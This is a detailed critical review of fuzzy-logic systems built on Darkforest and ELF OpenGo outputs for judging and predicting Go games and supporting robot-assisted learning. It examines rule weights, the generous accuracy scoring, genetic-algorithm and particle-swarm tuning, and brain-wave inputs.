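| Version | w₁ to w₅ | w₆ | Black's rate at move 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 88.5% |
| 2 | 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.1 | 74.2% |
| 3 | 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | −0.1 | 71.9% |

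The paper gives 72.01% for version 2, but the terms it lists add up to 74.2%. Its general formula also has a minus sign before the last term where the example has a plus, which would swap versions 2 and 3. In the example, version 2 gives a player a little credit for ignoring all five suggestions, which is hard to justify.

### How a table of weights becomes 324 rules

The simulation numbers and win rates have three fuzzy sets each (Low, Medium and High), and the top-move rates have two (Low and High), so the full rule base has 3⁴ × 2² = 324 rules. Lee and colleagues did not fit these rules to the results of games. They chose a weight for each input and a number of points for each of its sets:

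| Input | Weight | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black's simulation number | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| White's simulation number | 2.3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Black's win rate | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| White's win rate | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Black's top-move rate | 1 | 2 | – | 1 |
| White's top-move rate | 1 | 1 | – | 2 |

More points favour White. Multiplying each input's points by its weight and adding the six products reproduces the verdicts of all 20 rules printed in the paper. Totals from 16.4 to 19.4 give Black a possible advantage, totals from 20.4 to 25.8 are uncertain, and totals from 26.8 to 28.8 give White a possible advantage. For example, when White's win rate is Medium, White's top-move rate is High and everything else is Low, the total is 7.5 + 2.3 + 9 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 26.8, and the rule gives White a possible advantage. If Black's top-move rate is also High, the total drops to 25.8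 and the verdict becomes uncertain.

If the other 304 rules follow the same pattern, the rule base amounts to a points total with four cut-offs, and the fuzzy sets smooth the steps between them. In that case, the six-row table explains the system better than the rules do.

Black's win rate has the largest weight, although Lee and colleagues write that the simulation numbers are the most important inputs and have higher weights than the rest. The weights also differ between the two colours, so White can get less credit than Black for the same lead. Suppose that both simulation numbers are High and both top-move rates are Low. If Black's win rate is High and White's is Medium, the total is 19.4 and Black has a possible advantage. If the two win rates are swapped, the total is 24.4 and the situation is uncertain.

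The simulation numbers cause another problem because their fuzzy sets suit a search of 20,000 simulations. Low is the trapezoid [0, 0, 2556, 7122], and High starts at 12,637. With a limit of 10,000 simulations, neither player's number can be High, and with a limit of 1,500, both are always fully Low. The group ran tests at both limits. Unless it rescaled the sets, the input that Lee and colleagues consider most important was constant in the 1,500-simulation runs. The points total could then only lie between 16.8 and 28.8, and under the printed rules no total in that range gives either player an obvious advantage, however one-sided the game is.

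### From single moves to the whole game

The prediction agent in *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* takes the six-input rules' output for every move, divides the game into three or four equal stretches, and examines a window of 11 moves around the end of each stretch. In a 178-move game with four stretches, the windows are moves 40–50, 85–95, 130–140 and 168–178.

Within each window, the agent counts how often each verdict occurs, leaving out the uncertain ones, and keeps the most common. An obvious advantage for Black counts as −2, a possible advantage for Black as −1, and the same verdicts for White as +2 and +1. A window with only uncertain verdicts counts as 0. The agent multiplies each window's score by a weight and adds up the results. The paper doesn't give the values of the weights. Black is winning if the sum is negative, and White is winning if it is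 positive. The advantage is obvious if the sum is −2 or lower, or 2 or higher.

Leaving out the uncertain verdicts makes a big difference to the score. In the paper's main example, Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, resigned after 128 moves against Master, who was White. Over the last six moves, the rules gave White a possible advantage on the first and last, and were uncertain on the four in between. If the other five moves in the window were uncertain too, the agent would still give a score of +1, the same as if all 11 verdicts had been a possible advantage for White.

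Darkforest's win rates for the same position were much clearer, between 0.23 and 0.32 for the moves it suggested for Black. The group's platform also displays the verdicts of simpler methods. One of them, almost certainly the comparison of the two win rates, gave White an obvious advantage on all six moves. Another, probably the comparison of simulation numbers, gave Black an obvious advantage on all six. If so, this confirms that simulation numbers are a poor guide to who is ahead.

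The weights may explain why the rules were so cautious. When both simulation numbers are Low and the top-move rates are in the same set, the rules give White a possible advantage only if Black's win rate is Low and White's is High. If White's win rate is Medium instead, the total is 25.8, which counts as uncertain.

### Accuracy on 60 games that Master won

Lee and colleagues tested the assessment agent on the 60 online games that Master played against professionals in December 2016 and January 2017. Master won them all, 31 as White and 29 as Black, so always naming White would have been right 52% of the time. The researchers ran Darkforest on the games with different simulation limits and graphics processors (GPUs). The last column below is the number of games in which Darkforest's own final win rate was higher for the winner:

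| Experiment | Simulations per move | GPU model | Rules | Darkforest's last win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | Tesla K80 | 58 of 60 (96.67%) | at most 59 |
| 2 | 20,000 | GTX 1080 | 60 of 60 (100%) | at most 58 |
| 3 | 10,000 | Tesla K80 | 60 of 60 (100%) | at most 59 |
| 4 | 10,000 | GTX 1080 | 60 of 60 (100%) | at most 59 |

Darkforest's last win rate put the losing player ahead in game 29 in experiments 1 and 3, in game 22 in experiments 2 and 4, and in game 46 in experiment 2. Lee and colleagues write that the exceptions "include" these games, so the list may be incomplete. Master won game 29 by half a point, so misjudging a single point would be enough to predict the wrong winner. Master won game 22 by 4.5 points and game 46 by resignation.

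The rules' two mistakes in 240 attempts can't be compared fairly with Darkforest's total of at least five, because the rules had several chances at each game. Lee and colleagues tried two ways of scoring. Method 1 uses the verdict on the last move. Method 2, which produced the figures in the table, uses the verdicts on the last five moves and counts the game as right if any of them matches the result. If all five are uncertain, it goes further back until it finds five that are not. A game in which the rules favour Black on four moves and White on one therefore counts as right whoever wins.

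Method 2 is so generous that random guesses would score well. If each of the five verdicts named Black or White at random, at least one would match the winner with probability 1 − (1/2)⁵ = 0.969, or in about 58 of 60 games, which is what the rules scored in experiment 1. The rules' verdicts were not random, since successive verdicts depend on nearly the same position and usually agree. But an accuracy of 97 or 100% under Method 2 is not evidence of skill. Method 2 also cannot predict a winner, because it uses the result to choose among the five verdicts. A fair test would apply Method 1 to both the rules and Darkforest's win rate, or give Darkforest five chances as well.

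Lee and colleagues observe that the accuracy of the rules is higher than Darkforest's average win rate, but these are different quantities. An engine that gave the winner a 75% chance in every game would have an average win rate of 75% for the winners and an accuracy of 100%.

The test was also easy because it used the ends of games. Of the 60 games, 45 ended when a professional resigned, which strong players do once they see no way to win. Earlier positions are harder to judge. In Master's 254-move game against Nie Weiping, Darkforest gave Nie the higher win rate at move 100 with 500, 5,000 or 10,000 simulations. By move 200, it gave Master at least 94% at all three settings. A correct verdict at move 100 would be more useful than one at the end to someone who wants to know who is winning.

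The group tested the prediction agent on ten games, seven from the Master series and three between amateurs and Darkforest. With three stretches, the agent named the right winner in nine games. With four, it also got the tenth, in which Darkforest beat a 1-dan amateur. An agent that is right 90% of the time would get ten out of ten in about 35% of such tests, so the result is no reason to prefer four stretches. Darkforest's win rate had already identified the winner in all seven Master games. In a separate test that used only the verdicts from the last ten moves, the rules got one of those seven wrong on one server with 1,500 simulations.

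Rules of this kind could in principle predict winners better than the engine does. In the *Journal of Go Studies*, Rendu found that people, even 9-dan professionals, win less often than an engine's win rate implies, and gave a formula that adjusts the win rate for the player's strength and the move number. Fuzzy rules might learn a similar correction. Showing this would require a test on positions from the middle of many games between people, with Darkforest's win rate as the baseline.

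### A top-move rate that depends on the server

Lee and colleagues ran the Master games on three servers. On the server with Tesla K80 cards, the average top-move rate stayed near 80% at 20,000, 10,000 and 3,000 simulations. On the server with GTX 1080 cards, it stayed near 50% at the same settings. It was also near 50% on a smaller server in Tainan with Quadro cards. The games were identical, so the players' skill can't explain the gap. Lee and colleagues conclude that the top-move rate is more closely related to the GPU model than to the number of simulations. But each GPU model was in a different server, so a difference in software or settings could also have caused the gap.

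The lower figure looks like the faulty one. The group analysed two games between teams of professionals on Facebook's own server and found top-move rates between 81% and 96%. But it had designed its fuzzy sets from an earlier collection of 48 games, in which the rate averaged 38% and never exceeded 50%. A rate of 80% is far above that range and would presumably count as High for almost anyone.

This matters less when both players' rates change together. If both go from Low to High, Black's top-move rate contributes one point less to the total and White's contributes one point more, so the changes cancel. But the rates do not always change together. In Chou's game against Master, Darkforest's suggestions on the K80 server with 20,000 simulations included 32 of Chou's 59 moves and 53 of Master's 59. On the Quadro server with 3,000 simulations, they included 28 and 30, which reduced the difference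 between the players from 21 moves to 2.

Darkforest's mistakes about the winner also seem to depend on the server. It misjudged the winner of game 29 on the K80 server at both 20,000 and 10,000 simulations, and the winner of game 22 on the GTX 1080 server at the same two settings. For the shorter searches, Lee and colleagues describe the accuracy of the rules as "very high" everywhere except on the Quadro server with 1,500 simulations, where they call it "medium". Anyone using these rules on another computer would first have to check that Darkforest's numbers there resemble those from the group's machines.

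### Commentary and teaching

The group's main aim, which included predicting the winner, was to help people learn Go. Lee and colleagues base their design on dynamic assessment, which makes teaching part of the test, and on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the gap between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help. Here the help comes from Darkforest. During a game, PALRO, a robot made by the Japanese company Fujisoft, reads out Darkforest's top three suggestions for the next move. It can also encourage the player or suggest a sip of tea.

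After the game, a program fills in a fixed template. For each player, it lists the three moves with the highest simulation numbers, the three with the lowest, the moves with the highest and lowest win rates, the average win rate and the top-move rate. The last line gives the only overall judgement, stating that the game was favourable to Black, favourable to White or uncertain. The other lines put Darkforest's output into sentences.

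The commentary on Chou's game has two versions, one from the K80 server with 20,000 simulations and one from the Quadro server with 3,000. Both find the game favourable to White and put Black's highest win rate at move 17. Each also lists 12 moves with high or low simulation numbers, but the two lists share no moves. Part of the reason is that many moves reach the limit on simulations and tie for first place. In the 3,000-simulation version, all six of the "highest" moves have exactly 3,017 simulations. The moves a learner would go back to study therefore depend on which server produced the commentary.

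Human commentators talk about the board. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes a collection of about 100,000 comments by professionals and top amateurs, each matched to a position. In one, the commentator suggests that Black jump to the star point at the bottom centre, and adds that Black is behind and must now try something drastic. The 2017 template cannot produce such a remark because it receives no information about how the stones relate to each other.

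Language models can produce remarks of this kind, though they often get them wrong. In *GameCommBench*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) had six models comment on chess, Go, football, basketball and the video game League of Legends. They broke the models' analysis into single claims and the links between them, and had another language model check each one against the state of the game. In a sample covering all five games, only about 36% passed on average. The models had their reasoning modes switched off or set to the minimum, so they might do better with more reasoning. The Tainan template makes fewer such mistakes because it includes very little analysis.

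The players liked the robot. Yi-Min Hsieh, a 6-dan professional, teamed up with Darkforest and PALRO against Chou at a conference in July 2016 and lost. She said that it was like having a partner "to fight together rather than fight alone", and that PALRO could help children learn. Lu-An Lin, a schoolgirl and 6-dan amateur, found playing with Darkforest helpful and interesting, and said that the robot's singing and dancing refreshed her during the game. These comments from a few invited players describe how the sessions felt, and neither paper tests whether anyone played better afterwards.

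Later comments from the group's players are more mixed. In *PFML-based Semantic BCI Agent for Game of Go Learning and Prediction* (2019), Lin, by then 7-dan, recalls that beating Darkforest had been a dream three years earlier but was now easy after a few rounds of practice. When Darkforest was her partner, she sometimes ignored its suggestions, and once had to recover from a bad position it had put her in. Yi-Hsiu Lee, an 8-dan professional who played with the robot PALRO and ELF OpenGo, misheard the robot at move 73 and placed his stone on the wrong point. His side's win rate began to fall from that move, but he still won after his opponent made a mistake.

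## Rules tuned to reproduce ELF OpenGo's win rate, 2019

In a paper for a June 2019 conference in Wellington, New Zealand, the Tainan group (Lee and colleagues) kept the six Darkforest inputs from its 2017 systems but changed the output from the winner of a game to an estimate of ELF OpenGo's win rate. They then used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, to adjust the fuzzy sets and bring the output closer to that win rate.

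Fidelity is the right measure for rules meant to reproduce ELF OpenGo's win rate. The group had the data to calculate it, but the paper gives no error figure. It includes curves for two of the 60 games and a statement that the win rates show "a tendency to approach" ELF OpenGo's after learning.

Lee and colleagues print the untuned fuzzy sets in full and 20 of the training records. These are enough to work out what the rules do before tuning, which of their errors tuning could remove, and how well a much simpler formula does on the same 20 records.

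### The training and test data

The data come from the 60 online games that AlphaGo Master won against professionals, which the group had already used in 2017. Each record covers one move by Black and White's reply. It contains Darkforest's simulation number, win rate and top-move rate for each player, and ELF OpenGo's win rate for each player as the target. Games 1 to 45 supply 4,178 training records, and games 46 to 60 supply 1,428 test records. (The paper calls the test games "the last fifty games", which must be a slip for fifteen.)

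The group was right not to split any game between the training and test sets. But the test games still closely resemble the training games, because Master plays and wins all of them. A good score on the test games would not show how well the rules work on games between amateurs, the people the group wants to teach.

Tuning could also produce rules that match the win rate by recognising Master. In one of the 2017 runs, Darkforest's suggestions included far more of Master's moves than of its opponent's. If Master usually has the higher top-move rate, the rules could identify it by comparing the two players' rates, then give it a high win rate. This would also work on the test games but fail on games without Master. The printed records don't show whether this happened. In the first game, where Master was White, Black had the higher rate after fifteen moves each (0.933 against 0.867).

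Lee and colleagues do not state which version of ELF OpenGo they ran or how many simulations it used per move, both of which affect the target win rates. They cite Facebook's announcement of May 2018, so the win rates may come from an early model rather than the stronger final one. They also rescale Darkforest's simulation numbers to between 0 and 1 without giving the divisor. Half of the 40 simulation numbers in the printed records are exactly 1, presumably because the search reached its limit.

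### Most of the 144 rules have nothing to do

The rule base has 144 rules, one for every combination of the input sets. Many of these combinations cannot arise in play, or rarely do.

The two win rates have three sets each, which makes nine pairs. Each pair occurs in 2⁴ = 16 of the 144 rules, one for every setting of the other four inputs. Two of the pairs, both High and both Low, would mean that both players are winning or both are losing, and they account for 32 rules. Membership in High begins at 0.6 and membership in Low ends at 0.4, so these 32 rules can fire only if the two win rates add up to more than 1.2 or less than 0.8. In the 20 printed records, the sum stays between 0.977 and 1.017. It differs slightly from 1 because the two numbers come from separate searches, one before Black's move and one before White's reply. Darkforest's estimate would have to change by more than 0.2 between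 the two searches for any of the 32 rules to fire.

The sets for the top-move rates leave even more rules unused. They are Low [−1, −1, −0.2, 0.2] and High [−0.2, 0.2, 1, 1], but the rate in the printed records is a plain share of moves and can't be negative. A player's rate is fully High once it reaches 0.2, and even a rate of 0 is only half Low. Average rates in the group's 2017 data ranged from 38% to about 80%. So after the opening moves, nearly every player's rate is High, and the 108 rules that need a Low rate for at least one player have no effect.

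That leaves 36 rules in which both top-move rates are High. Eight of them require the impossible pairs of win rates, so 28 remain. If the win rates add up to exactly 1, only 12 of the 28 can fire at full strength, because the win rates must then both be Medium, or one must be High and the other Low. The simulation numbers determine which of the remaining rules fire, but they don't vary much either, since 33 of the 40 printed values are fully High.

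The paper prints 16 of its rules. As printed, all 16 have both win rates High or both Low, so none would apply to a real position. The printed list also has mistakes. Rules 5 to 8 repeat rules 1 to 4, and rules 139 and 140 describe White's simulation number as Medium, a fuzzy set that only the win rates have. The columns may have been mixed up. If the repeats are also in the rule base, some combinations of inputs have no rule.

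It is also unclear how one list of rules serves both players. The output column is headed only "EWR", for ELF win rate, but there are separate learned fuzzy sets for Black and White. If the group used the same rules for both players without swapping the inputs, a rule that gives Black a High win rate would also give White a High win rate. The win rates from two separately tuned systems also might not add up to 1.

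### Eleven positions with the same output

The first fifteen records come from the first 30 moves of the first game. In the fifteenth, both simulation numbers are 1, the win rates are 0.493 for Black and 0.507 for White, and the top-move rates are 0.933 and 0.867. Each number lies on the flat top of a fuzzy set, so exactly one rule fires, at full strength. It requires both simulation numbers to be High, both win rates to be Medium and both top-move rates to be High.

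The same rule fires at full strength, and alone, in ten of the other records. Before tuning, the system must give all eleven positions the same output:

| Record | Darkforest's win rate for Black | ELF OpenGo's win rate for Black |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.515 | 0.458 |
| 3 | 0.513 | 0.457 |
| 5 | 0.529 | 0.472 |
| 6 | 0.533 | 0.472 |
| 7 | 0.531 | 0.481 |
| 9 | 0.533 | 0.481 |
| 11 | 0.509 | 0.437 |
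| 12 | 0.513 | 0.412 |
| 13 | 0.517 | 0.403 |
| 14 | 0.508 | 0.346 |
| 15 | 0.493 | 0.294 |

ELF OpenGo's estimate for Black falls from 0.48, a roughly even game, to 0.29, a clear disadvantage. Darkforest's estimate drops by only 0.04 over the same range, and the rules do not reproduce even that small change.

The paper does not give this rule's conclusion. The output has four sets, and the two plausible ones for a balanced position are Medium Low [0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.55] and Medium High [0.4, 0.55, 0.7, 0.8]. Their centres of gravity are 0.365 and 0.611, so the system would output one of these numbers for all eleven positions. No output set is centred on 0.5, so the untuned system can't rate a game as even when only one rule fires.

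The root mean squared error, which is the square root of the MSE, shows how far each of these outputs is from ELF OpenGo's win rate for Black. The best possible constant for the eleven records is their average, 0.428:

| Estimate | Error on the 11 records |
|---|---|
| Untuned rule, if it concludes Medium High | 0.191 |
| Darkforest's win rate, unchanged | 0.101 |
| Untuned rule, if it concludes Medium Low | 0.086 |
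| Best constant | 0.058 |

Darkforest's win rate does worse than the constant here because it is too high for Black in all eleven positions, by 0.089 on average. It also does worse for White, with an error of 0.112, compared with 0.066 for the best constant.

These are consecutive or nearly consecutive positions from the opening of a single game, and a constant does well in a sample where the target hardly changes. The last five training records come from the end of game 45, where Black is almost certain to win. On all 20 printed records, the best constant has an error of 0.243 and Darkforest's win rate has an error of 0.094. Neither sample can represent the 1,428 test records. The group could have calculated both baselines on those records with a few lines of code.

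### How the genetic algorithm tunes the sets

An expert's guess about where Medium ends and High begins is unlikely to be the best one for reproducing ELF OpenGo's win rate. The system has 18 fuzzy sets, including those of the output, and each has four corner points, for a total of 72 numbers. Of these, 28 lie at the ends of the scales and would normally stay there. The other 44 can be tuned, as long as the four corners of each set stay in order.

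There is no simple formula for the best 44 numbers. The minimum and maximum operations in the rules produce an error surface with many kinks and flat areas, and a small change to one corner may do nothing at all if no record lies on the slope next to it. A genetic algorithm copes with this because it only needs to compare complete candidates. In its standard form it works like this:

1. It starts with a population of candidates, each a list of corner points.
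2. It runs the rules with each candidate's sets on the training records and measures how far the outputs are from ELF OpenGo's win rates.
3. It picks pairs of parents, favouring candidates with small errors.
4. It combines each pair into new candidates (crossover) and changes some numbers at random (mutation).
5. The new candidates replace most or all of the old ones, and the process repeats from step 2.

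If one candidate has a better position for the output set Medium Low and another has a better boundary between Low and Medium for Black's win rate, crossover can produce a child with both improvements. Mutation introduces values that neither parent has, for instance by moving a corner from 0.40 to 0.46.

Lee and colleagues set the crossover rate to 0.9, the mutation rate to 0.1 and the number of generations to 10,000. A crossover rate of 0.9 normally means that nine in ten pairs of parents exchange numbers and the rest pass theirs on unchanged. A mutation rate of 0.1 can mean a one in ten chance of changing for each number or for each candidate, and Lee and colleagues don't specify which. If it applies to each number, a child with 44 free numbers would have more than four random changes on average. That is a large number late in the search, when most changes to a good candidate make it worse.

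The paper also leaves out the exact error that the algorithm minimises, the way it selects parents, and the population size, which strongly affects the computing effort. With a population of 50, for example, 10,000 generations would mean half a million candidates and about two billion runs of the rules.

It is also unclear whether the algorithm changed anything besides the fuzzy sets. The abstract mentions improvements to the "knowledge base and rule base", but the results include only learned sets. If the algorithm could also change the rules' conclusions, it had 144 more choices to make, with four options each. That would give it far more freedom to fit the 45 training games, making the error on the test games even more important.

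### Which errors tuning can remove

Tuning can easily correct a constant error. If the rule in the worked example concludes Medium Low, moving all four corners of that set up by 0.06 raises the output from 0.365 to 0.425. The error on the eleven records then drops from 0.086 to 0.058, the same as for the best constant. But every rule that concludes Medium Low uses the same set, so the shift also changes the output in all the other positions where such a rule fires. The algorithm can't adjust one rule's output alone unless it can also change that rule's conclusion.

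Getting below 0.058 requires different outputs for different records, so tuning has to break up the flat top of Medium and make the neighbouring sets overlap near 0.5. Two rules with different conclusions then fire together, and their balance shifts as the win rate changes. Giving Medium a pointed top isn't enough, because if only one rule fires, a lower degree of membership just cuts its output set off lower down and the centre of gravity barely moves. Cutting Medium Low off at half its height, for example, changes the output from 0.365 to 0.369.

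The overlap would also have to be narrow. Darkforest's win rates for Black in the eleven records span 0.040 and ELF OpenGo's span 0.187, so the output must change more than four times as fast as the input. With the tuned sets, a Darkforest win rate of 0.49 would count as noticeably worse than one of 0.53. That could be correct for ELF OpenGo, but a Go player who reads "Low" in a rule would not expect it to describe a nearly even game.

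A similar adjustment can extend the range of the output. In three of the last five training records, only one rule fires, at full strength, with Black's win rate High and White's Low. If that rule concludes High, the untuned output is 0.873. ELF OpenGo's win rate is about 0.994, so the output is slightly further from it than the Darkforest win rate used as input, which is between 0.879 and 0.885. Narrowing the output set High to [0.98, 0.99, 1, 1] would raise the output to 0.992.

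This also has a drawback, because a narrow set has little area and therefore little influence on the centre of gravity. If one rule supports High to the degree 0.5 and another supports Medium High equally, the output is 0.72 with the original sets but 0.62 with the narrow High set, close to what Medium High would give alone. As the position improves for Black, the output would stay near 0.6 for a while and then jump towards 0.99. The algorithm could smooth the jump by narrowing Medium High as well, but then it would have to adjust the other sets again. Ten thousand generations may be enough to find a good compromise, but confirming that would require an error figure.

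Some errors would remain with any tuning algorithm. Records 11 and 14 have almost the same Darkforest win rate for Black, 0.5087 and 0.5083, but ELF OpenGo gives Black 0.437 in record 11 and 0.346 in record 14. Their other inputs differ a little. Black's simulation number is 0.83 in record 11 and 0.64 in record 14, and White's win rate is 0.487 in record 11 and 0.509 in record 14. Tuning could separate the records by placing a boundary between these values, but the boundary would apply to every game, and there is no reason to think that a smaller simulation number for Black generally means that ELF OpenGo rates Black's position 0.09 lower. Over three moves by each player, ELF OpenGo detected something that Darkforest's search did not, and the six inputs contain little or no information about it.

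### What the published curves can show

The paper's results section plots each player's learned fuzzy sets, without listing their corner points, and the win rates throughout games 11 and 46. Each game has three curves per player, showing Darkforest's win rate, ELF OpenGo's win rate and the output of the tuned rules. The sentence about a "tendency to approach" refers to the fuzzy-set plots, but it must be about the win-rate curves, because the fuzzy-set plots contain no win rates to compare.

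Game 11 is a training game, so its curves show how well the algorithm fitted data it had already used. Only game 46 is a test game. It was not an obviously easy one, because in one of the group's 2017 runs Darkforest's last win rate favoured the player who lost. If the tuned rules followed ELF OpenGo's win rate through this game, they did more than copy Darkforest. But one game out of fifteen is weak evidence, and the paper does not explain how the group chose it.

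A "tendency to approach" the target could also describe very different results. Moving an output set by 0.06 is enough to bring the eleven outputs closer to ELF OpenGo's win rates on average, without making the rules any better at distinguishing between the positions. The paper concludes that learning can improve the system's predictions. This is very likely true of the training games, because the algorithm searches for that improvement, but it doesn't establish how large the improvement was or whether it carried over to the test games.

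The algorithm depends on random numbers, so each run could put the boundary of a "high" win rate in a different place, but the paper does not compare several runs.

### A curve with two numbers

The most telling baseline for the tuned rules is a simple curve from Darkforest's win rate to ELF OpenGo's, and the printed records give a rough idea of how good one might be. Let d be Darkforest's win rate for Black and e the estimate of ELF OpenGo's. A natural choice is a straight line in the logarithms of the odds:

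log(e/(1 − e)) = 2.78 × log(d/(1 − d)) − 0.48

The factor of 2.78 stretches Darkforest's moderate win rates away from 0.5, and the 0.48 shifts the result in White's favour. The curve turns a win rate of 0.53 into 0.46 and one of 0.88 into 0.994. The factor and the shift both come from matching the average of the eleven opening records and the average of the last five.

| Estimate | Error on the 11 records | Error on all 20 records |
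|---|---|---|
| Best constant for each sample | 0.058 | 0.243 |
| Darkforest's win rate, unchanged | 0.101 | 0.094 |
| Two-number curve | 0.035 | 0.035 |

The curve removes about two thirds of the error in Darkforest's win rate on both samples. It works on the opening records because Darkforest's small changes mostly go in the same direction as ELF OpenGo's larger ones. The flat top of Medium discards this information.

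This is a fit to 20 records from two games, not a test. The shift of 0.48 is especially suspicious because it puts Black's win rate at only 0.38 when Darkforest's evaluation is even. It probably reflects the first game, in which Master took an early lead as White. A fit to all 45 training games might well have a smaller shift and a larger error. The tuned rules may beat the curve on the test games, as they should with five more inputs and dozens of adjustable numbers.

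The eleven records also allow a rough estimate of the lowest error a surrogate could reach. ELF OpenGo's win rates for the two players, like Darkforest's, come from successive searches, and their sum typically differs from 1 by about 0.02. If random variation in the search caused all of this difference, the lowest possible error would be about 0.014. Some of the difference must come from the move played between the searches, so the true minimum is probably lower. Either way, an error of 0.035 would leave room for improvement.

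### What the robots needed from the rules

The group built the system for robots that help people learn Go. On 17 January 2019, two professionals, Yi-Hsiu Lee and Hirofumi Ohashi, tried the robots at Tokyo Metropolitan University, while the engines ran on computers in Taiwan and at Osaka Prefecture University. The robot PALRO announced the top suggested move, and the robot iPadrone displayed the win rate. Lee and colleagues report that the robots worked well. The session tested whether the connection between the machines was stable, so its success is not evidence of the rules' accuracy.

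ELF OpenGo runs on the group's platform alongside Darkforest, so a robot can display ELF OpenGo's real win rate without the rules. The rules also don't save computation, since they need a full Darkforest search for every position. They could therefore be useful only for helping people understand ELF OpenGo's estimate or for showing how the two engines differ.

Most of the paper's discussion of what learners need does not involve the rules. Lee and colleagues warn that a robot that recommends a move every turn will stop players from thinking for themselves. They suggest that it could instead offer help when the player has been thinking for a long time, when the player's brain activity indicates a need for a hint, or when the game has reached a turning point.

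Detecting turning points would be a demanding use for the rules. Between records 11 and 15, ELF OpenGo's win rate for Black falls from 0.437 to 0.294, which looks like a moment when a learner playing Black would want advice. Darkforest's falls from 0.509 to 0.493, and the untuned rules' output doesn't change. A surrogate could have a small average error over a whole game and still miss the few moves where the win rate changes quickly. A better measure for this purpose would be how closely the rules' changes in win rate from one record to the next match ELF OpenGo's.

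To explain why a move is good, Lee and colleagues propose a separate method, showing the player what could happen next. In their tic-tac-toe example, a player about to choose a poor square sees the positions that would follow and can reconsider. In Go, the robot would send a candidate move to the platform, receive the engine's suggested replies, choose one, and repeat this a few times to reach a future position worth showing. Like a human teacher's explanation, such a sequence is about stones on the board. The fuzzy rules, which use six numbers, cannot represent it.

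### Competitions and later work

The group also turned the problem into a competition in which teams used FML and machine learning on data from Go games. Lee and colleagues announced one for the Wellington conference. Another followed two weeks later at FUZZ-IEEE 2019, a fuzzy systems conference in New Orleans, and took up a whole morning, according to IEEE Computational Intelligence Magazine (2020). A team that included three of the Wellington paper's nine authors came third, according to an award notice from Tokyo Metropolitan University (2019). The organisers' page *AI-FML Content Curation* lists teams and placings from 2020, when many participants were schoolchildren. Neither these notices nor the freely available parts of the group's later papers give an error figure for the Go data.

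The later papers change the method. *Adaptive Fuzzy Neural Agent for Human and Machine Co-learning* (Lee, Tsai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses Go data from DeepMind and ELF OpenGo, and data from pupils in Taiwan and Japan. According to its abstract, a technique called patch learning improves the model on both kinds of data. The technique comes from *Patch Learning* (2019), by Wu and Mendel, who tested it on five problems such as fitting curves and predicting a chaotic time series.

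Patch learning starts by training a global model on all the data. It then finds the regions of the input space that contribute most to the error, called patches, and trains a separate model for each. Finally, it retrains the global model on the data outside the patches. If a new input lies in a patch, that patch's model computes the output. Otherwise, the global model does.

A patch would suit the weakness in the 2019 rules. The eleven opening records all lie in one region, where both win rates are Medium and the other inputs are High, and a single output has to cover them all. A patch there could have its own fuzzy sets, with several divisions between 0.49 and 0.54, while the global model kept its broad sets for the rest of the scale. Tuning would no longer have to balance accuracy in close games against accuracy in lopsided ones. The system would be somewhat harder to read, since "Medium"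 could mean different things inside and outside the patch, and the output could jump at the border. Records 11 and 14 would still be nearly as hard to tell apart, because the patch would use the same six inputs as the global model.

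## Rules that predict ELF OpenGo's win rate from a player's brain waves, 2019

The Tainan group submitted a second paper to the Wellington conference, *PFML-based Semantic BCI Agent for Game of Go Learning and Prediction*. BCI stands for brain-computer interface, and the P in PFML stands for particle swarm optimization, the method that tunes the fuzzy sets. The rules again predict ELF OpenGo's win rate, but four of the six inputs come from a headset that records the player's brain waves. The other two are ELF OpenGo's simulation number and the top-move rate.

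Rules based on a player's brain waves could match ELF OpenGo's win rate fairly well, because players react to the same positions that the engine evaluates. But these rules could not show how the engine calculates that rate, because it does not use brain waves as input.

### From brain waves to inputs

The headset records from eight points on the scalp. Software converts the signals into five indicators on a scale from 0 to 10 and updates them about once a second. Attention comes from alpha waves (8–12 Hz) at three points at the front of the head, which weaken when a person concentrates. Stress comes from alpha waves and the slower theta waves (4–8 Hz) at the same three points, so the two indicators overlap. Fatigue comes from alpha and theta waves at the back of the head. The last two indicators measure activity in the left and right halves of the brain. The rules use only the left one, because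 the group assumes that when one half becomes more active, the other becomes less active. The paper does not give the formulas for the indicators.

For each move, a program averages the readings of each indicator and calculates the "distance" from the previous move's average. If attention averages 6 on one move and 4.5 on the next, the input is 1.5. The paper does not define the distance, but inputs range from 0 to 10 and cannot be negative, so a rise and a fall of the same size presumably give the same input. The input would then be the same whether a player had just noticed their own terrible blunder or their opponent's.

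Using changes as inputs also hides whether a steady level is high or low. According to the paper, the amateur Lu-An Lin was under high stress throughout a game she lost with Darkforest as her partner. If her stress had stayed at 9, the input would have been 0, the same as for a relaxed player whose stress stayed at 1.

Thinking time also affects the inputs. A four-second move has about four readings, while a two-minute move has about 120. Averages of only a few readings vary more, so fast play can produce large changes in the inputs even when the player's state stays the same.

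### The rules

Each of the four brain-wave inputs has the fuzzy sets Low [0, 0, 0.5, 1], Medium [0.5, 1, 3, 4] and High [3, 4, 10, 10]. The simulation number and top-move rate have two sets each, so there are 3⁴ × 2² = 324 rules. The paper prints the first and the last:

- If all six inputs are Low, the win rate is Low.
- If all six inputs are High, the win rate is Very High.

If only one of these rules fires, and at full strength, the untuned system outputs 0.46 for the first and 0.87 for the second. It can therefore predict a very high win rate for a player whose attention, stress and fatigue all change sharply. The paper doesn't explain this. Some of the difference may come from the top-move rate, since a player who follows a strong engine's suggestions should do well. The tuning changes only the fuzzy sets, so it can't correct a rule with the wrong conclusion.

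### Particle swarm optimization

Like the genetic algorithm in the group's other 2019 system, particle swarm optimization works by comparing complete candidates. Each candidate, or particle, is a list of the corner points of all the sets. The algorithm treats this list as a position in space and moves the particle in steps towards the best positions found so far. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *PSO-based Fuzzy Markup Language for Student Learning Performance Evaluation and Educational Application*, give the update as

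vᵢ(t + 1) = w vᵢ(t) + c₁r₁(pᵢ − xᵢ(t)) + c₂r₂(g − xᵢ(t))

xᵢ(t + 1) = xᵢ(t) + vᵢ(t + 1)

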